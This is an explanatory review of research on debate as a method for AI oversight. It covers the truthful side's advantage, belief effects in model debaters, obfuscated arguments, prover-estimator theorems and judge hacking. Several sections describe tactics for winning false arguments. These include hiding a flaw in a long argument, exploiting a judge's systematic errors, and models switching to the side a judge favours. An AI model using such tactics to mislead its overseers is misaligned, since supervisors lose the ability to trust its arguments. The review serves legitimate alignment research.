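A story usually holds more support for the right answer than for the wrong one. If this causes the truthful side's advantage, the advantage should be large when debaters can quote, appear in opening statements before anyone has replied, and grow as debaters get better at searching the text. Results from the reading task fit this account well. Model judges did best when they saw only the quotes and needed only a round or two, and the correct side lost mostly when it chose its quotes badly. But the debaters Kenton and colleagues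 tested also did better when arguing for right answers in subjects where they had no text to quote, so the text can't be the whole explanation.

The 2018 proposal relies on a different cause, that false claims have flaws an opponent can point out. An opponent who replies should then help judges find the truth, and so should extra rounds. The evidence is mixed, since critics helped judges of code and puzzles, but extra rounds did not help model judges on the reading task.

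The judge also has to notice a flaw, and judges often did not in the logic puzzles that Kenton and colleagues used. Human judges miss flaws too. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 38% of the debates that judges got wrong involved a judge who missed a clear argument from the correct side. In 29%, the incorrect side had appealed to a judge's false intuition.

The truthful side's edge may instead come from honesty training. Developers train chat models to be truthful, so a model may defend a falsehood weakly or concede. If that explains the edge, pressure to win should reduce or remove it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* made each debater keep to one coherent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position and express it in different words.

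Honesty training doesn't fully explain the truthful side's edge, though. The most successful debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues were people, who had no such training. And when Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to win debates, judge accuracy rose.

Those human debaters had read the story and presumably knew which answer was right, so they may have argued better for what they believed. If models do the same, the side the debater believes has the advantage, even when the model is mistaken. Arnesen and colleagues came close to testing this. If belief were the only cause, the judge should usually have picked the wrong answer on questions that their untrained debater got wrong. It picked the right answer in about two thirds of those debates, though less often than on the other questions. The lower rate could be an effect of belief, or the questions a model gets wrong could just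 be harder to argue.

### Beliefs on questions without a right answer

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used 300 questions with no answer key to study belief separately from truth. Most are moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

Carro and colleagues asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which one of the models became inconsistent, which left 145. This measures a stable stance, and they call the method relatively weak because researchers disagree about what counts as a belief in a language model.

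Every model then debated every other, arguing both sides of each question in three turns of about 200 words. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model told to be objective. All four debaters had higher ratings when they argued for their own view, and they were also more persuasive for it in consultancies.

GPT-5-chat, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of arguments that the same debater wrote on the same question, one for its own view and one against, without being told which was which. It more often rated the argument against the debater's view as better on clarity, relevance and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). So the models seemed to write better arguments for positions they rejected, yet won more often with positions they held. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and leads to longer, more elaborate accounts that may seem better, but they are unsure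 whether this applies to language models.

The judge's own opinions may be a simpler explanation. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge saw each question 24 times with different debaters, and on average 84.5% of its verdicts on a question went to the same side. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial part. The debaters also shared some views. For example, when keeping a promise meant breaking the law, they consistently chose the law. If the judge shared these views too, debaters arguing for what they believed were often arguing for the side it already favoured, and could win with a weaker argument. This is unconfirmed because nobody measured the judge's beliefs.

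When the models could choose a side, they switched to the judge's side far more often if they were told that the judge's character and opinions ran against their own view than if they knew nothing about the judge. In formats where a model picks the answer it will defend, it may therefore pick the one the judge wants to hear.

Carro and colleagues interpret the higher ratings as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. This support is weak for factual questions because the study's questions had no right answers, so it could not measure judge accuracy or a correct-side advantage. In addition, a supervisor most needs help when a model's beliefs are false.

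### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The main theoretical threat to debate is a long false argument in which neither side can find the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions before human judges who knew less physics. They repeatedly improved the rules to stop evasion and ambiguity, but found no rule that stopped this tactic.

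For example, suppose a 617-digit number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime. If it weren't, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she splits the numbers up to the square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains one.

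Bob knows that one of the two claims is false but not which, so he has to guess. Alice then splits the range he chose in two, and he has to guess again. After ten splits, the chance that his range still contains the factor is 1 in 1,024. It takes about a thousand splits to reach a single number that the judge can test by division, and by then Bob has almost certainly lost. Bob could win the prime-counting game in the 2018 proposal because he knew the true count for each half, whereas here he knows only that Alice is wrong somewhere.

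Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. She needs no skill at factoring to make the argument, but Bob would need extraordinary skill to answer it.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble in practice, since a judge might learn that such arguments are suspect. Their physics debates worried them more. In those, a debater defending a false answer picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts that claim and argues that it implies the answer. After the debater has done this many times, the argument contains enough plausible but false premises to support almost anything.

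A long honest argument looks much the same to a judge as a long dishonest one with a hidden mistake. One side says every step is sound, the other insists there must be a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks holds up. In one honest physics argument, the debaters had listed about 30 claims and still written out less than half of the argument. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to rule for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. They concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to check or that fail only if many steps are wrong.

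A losing debater also has a reason to complicate the debate. The theoretical paper *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that losing players in games such as Go deliberately complicate the position, because a more random outcome improves their chances.

Language-model debaters have had little opportunity to use this tactic in experiments. Khan and colleagues' debates were short, and the deciding fact was usually a line in a story. Results from such debates are weak evidence about disputes with hundreds of steps.

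### What two theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, which does without the repeated splitting. In it, an honest debater with limited computing time can always win before a judge who has less. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. For a large change to a computer program, the debater who wrote the code would have to explain how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, points out that such an argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

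*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brought back the splitting of claims and changed Bob's role. Alice, the prover, gives her answer and breaks it into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each claim is true. Alice then picks one claim to pursue and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She earns points if the next round shows that she judged the direction of his error correctly. In the last round, a person checks the remaining claim.

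Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten claims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being the false one. These chances add up to 100%, so Bob is certain that the argument fails and can reject it without finding the flaw. If Alice pursues one of the claims, it is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate was off by only 0.1. If she does the same thing again, his error in the next round is about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing.

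The theorem depends on how sensitive an argument is to small doubts. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each supporting claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a critic has to overturn a quarter of those positive studies to erase the majority, so ρ is 4. A 1% doubt about each study then gives the conclusion at most a 4% chance of changing. In a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about every step can add up to certainty that one of them fails.

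For a debate with d levels of splitting, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds:

expected score of an honest Alice ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)

expected score of any Alice ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

The first bound holds on nearly all questions and against any Bob, but only if Alice can answer every smaller question correctly and has a stable argument. The second bound holds without either condition. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her score below that bound with a limited amount of extra computing, so an unstable or obfuscated argument doesn't help her. Bob allows a slack of η, and the computing he needs grows with 1/η².

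With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice scores at least 1/256, while an Alice who is right on 60% of questions scores at most 0.6/256 plus the slack. Training has to detect this small difference, which shrinks sharply with each additional level. The computation Bob needs also rises steeply with the number of claims in each split. By the theorem's formula, going from two claims to five multiplies it by 1,280.

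If training leads both players to the equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob gives the best response to it, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly. The first version of the proof mistakenly defined stability by conditional probabilities. In July 2026, the researchers revised the definition to use each claim's overall probability.

Some true answers may have only unstable arguments, and the protocol rejects these answers even when both debaters know they are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs may be unstable and that software could check them instead, leaving debate for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They don't know how common stable arguments are outside formal settings. The guarantee covers average scores, so the judge may still be wrong on individual questions. How to use the protocol to train language models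 is also an open question.

### Judges who make the same mistake every time

These theorems assume that the human judge rules correctly on the smallest claims. Systematic mistakes by the judge are more dangerous than random ones. For example, if a judge is right about 99% of small claims and always wrong about the rest, a debater who knows which claims the judge gets wrong can rest a false answer on one of them. Even when the opponent finds the false claim and steers the dispute to it, the judge rules the wrong way, and the correct side loses without having made a mistake.

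*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. The judge therefore has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater could reach, not just on average ones. Nearly all the experiments that can measure a correct-side advantage use fixed answers, and experiments with fixed answers test only the average case.

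Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries might reduce the risk, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives some support to this. In panels of seven copies of one model, outvoted judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while outvoted judges with the wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. But the researchers had assigned the minority judges their beliefs, and no debater was looking for the panel's shared blind spots.

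Anyone who wants to use debate to justify deploying a system has to deal with both problems. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketched a debate-based safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as a combination of theoretical and empirical evidence with many gaps still to fill. A case that relied on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem would have to show that training had reached the right equilibrium, that the model could find stable arguments for the questions in its intended use, that it could answer the smaller questions those arguments raise, and that people judge the final claims correctly. Debate experiments have mostly measured the judge's accuracy, which is close to the last requirement, and have rarely measured the others.

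### Does a growing advantage follow from any of this?

The source explanation predicts that the correct side's advantage grows with skill, up to a point. Suppose a story has six passages that support the right answer and two that support the wrong one. As debaters go from finding half of each side's passages to finding all of them, the correct side's lead grows from two passages (three against one) to four (six against two). It then stops growing because nothing is left to find. The prediction also requires a text to search, so it fits the hidden-text results better than the results where the judge saw everything.

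The truthful side's advantage can grow as models improve, even if the truth is no easier to defend, because debaters may argue better for what they believe. Suppose that in 70% of debates the judge picks the answer the model believes, whether or not it is right. If the model's beliefs are right on 60% of questions, the judge is right 54% of the time. If a more capable model is right on 90% of questions but argues no better, the judge's accuracy rises to 66%. On the questions the model gets wrong, the judge is still right only 30% of the time. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, the gap between arguing for and against a belief didn't clearly depend on overall persuasiveness, so better debating doesn't seem to remove this problem.

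If debaters become stronger by training to win, they would learn to argue falsehoods more competently, which could reduce any edge the truthful side gets from honesty training. In the Gemini experiment, a proposer that could choose its answer instead learned to ignore an instruction to be wrong, but a debater with an assigned answer doesn't have that option.

The refutation account doesn't clearly predict whether truthful positions win more often as debaters grow stronger. More skilful debaters find more flaws but also hide them better, and either ability could improve faster. In a debate about code, a critic can show that a program is wrong by giving one input on which it fails. In an obfuscated argument, a flaw is easy to hide and may be impossible to find, so extra skill could help the incorrect side more.

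The theorems don't show that the correct side's advantage grows as debaters get stronger. The 2018 result is that the truth wins under perfect play, but the advantage could shrink before it grows as debaters approach that point. Prover-estimator debate has no assigned wrong answers, so the advantage isn't defined for it. Its guarantee holds for weak and strong debaters alike, as long as Bob can use enough more compute than Alice. This would keep the truth from losing ground as models improve, but it gives no reason to expect its lead to grow.
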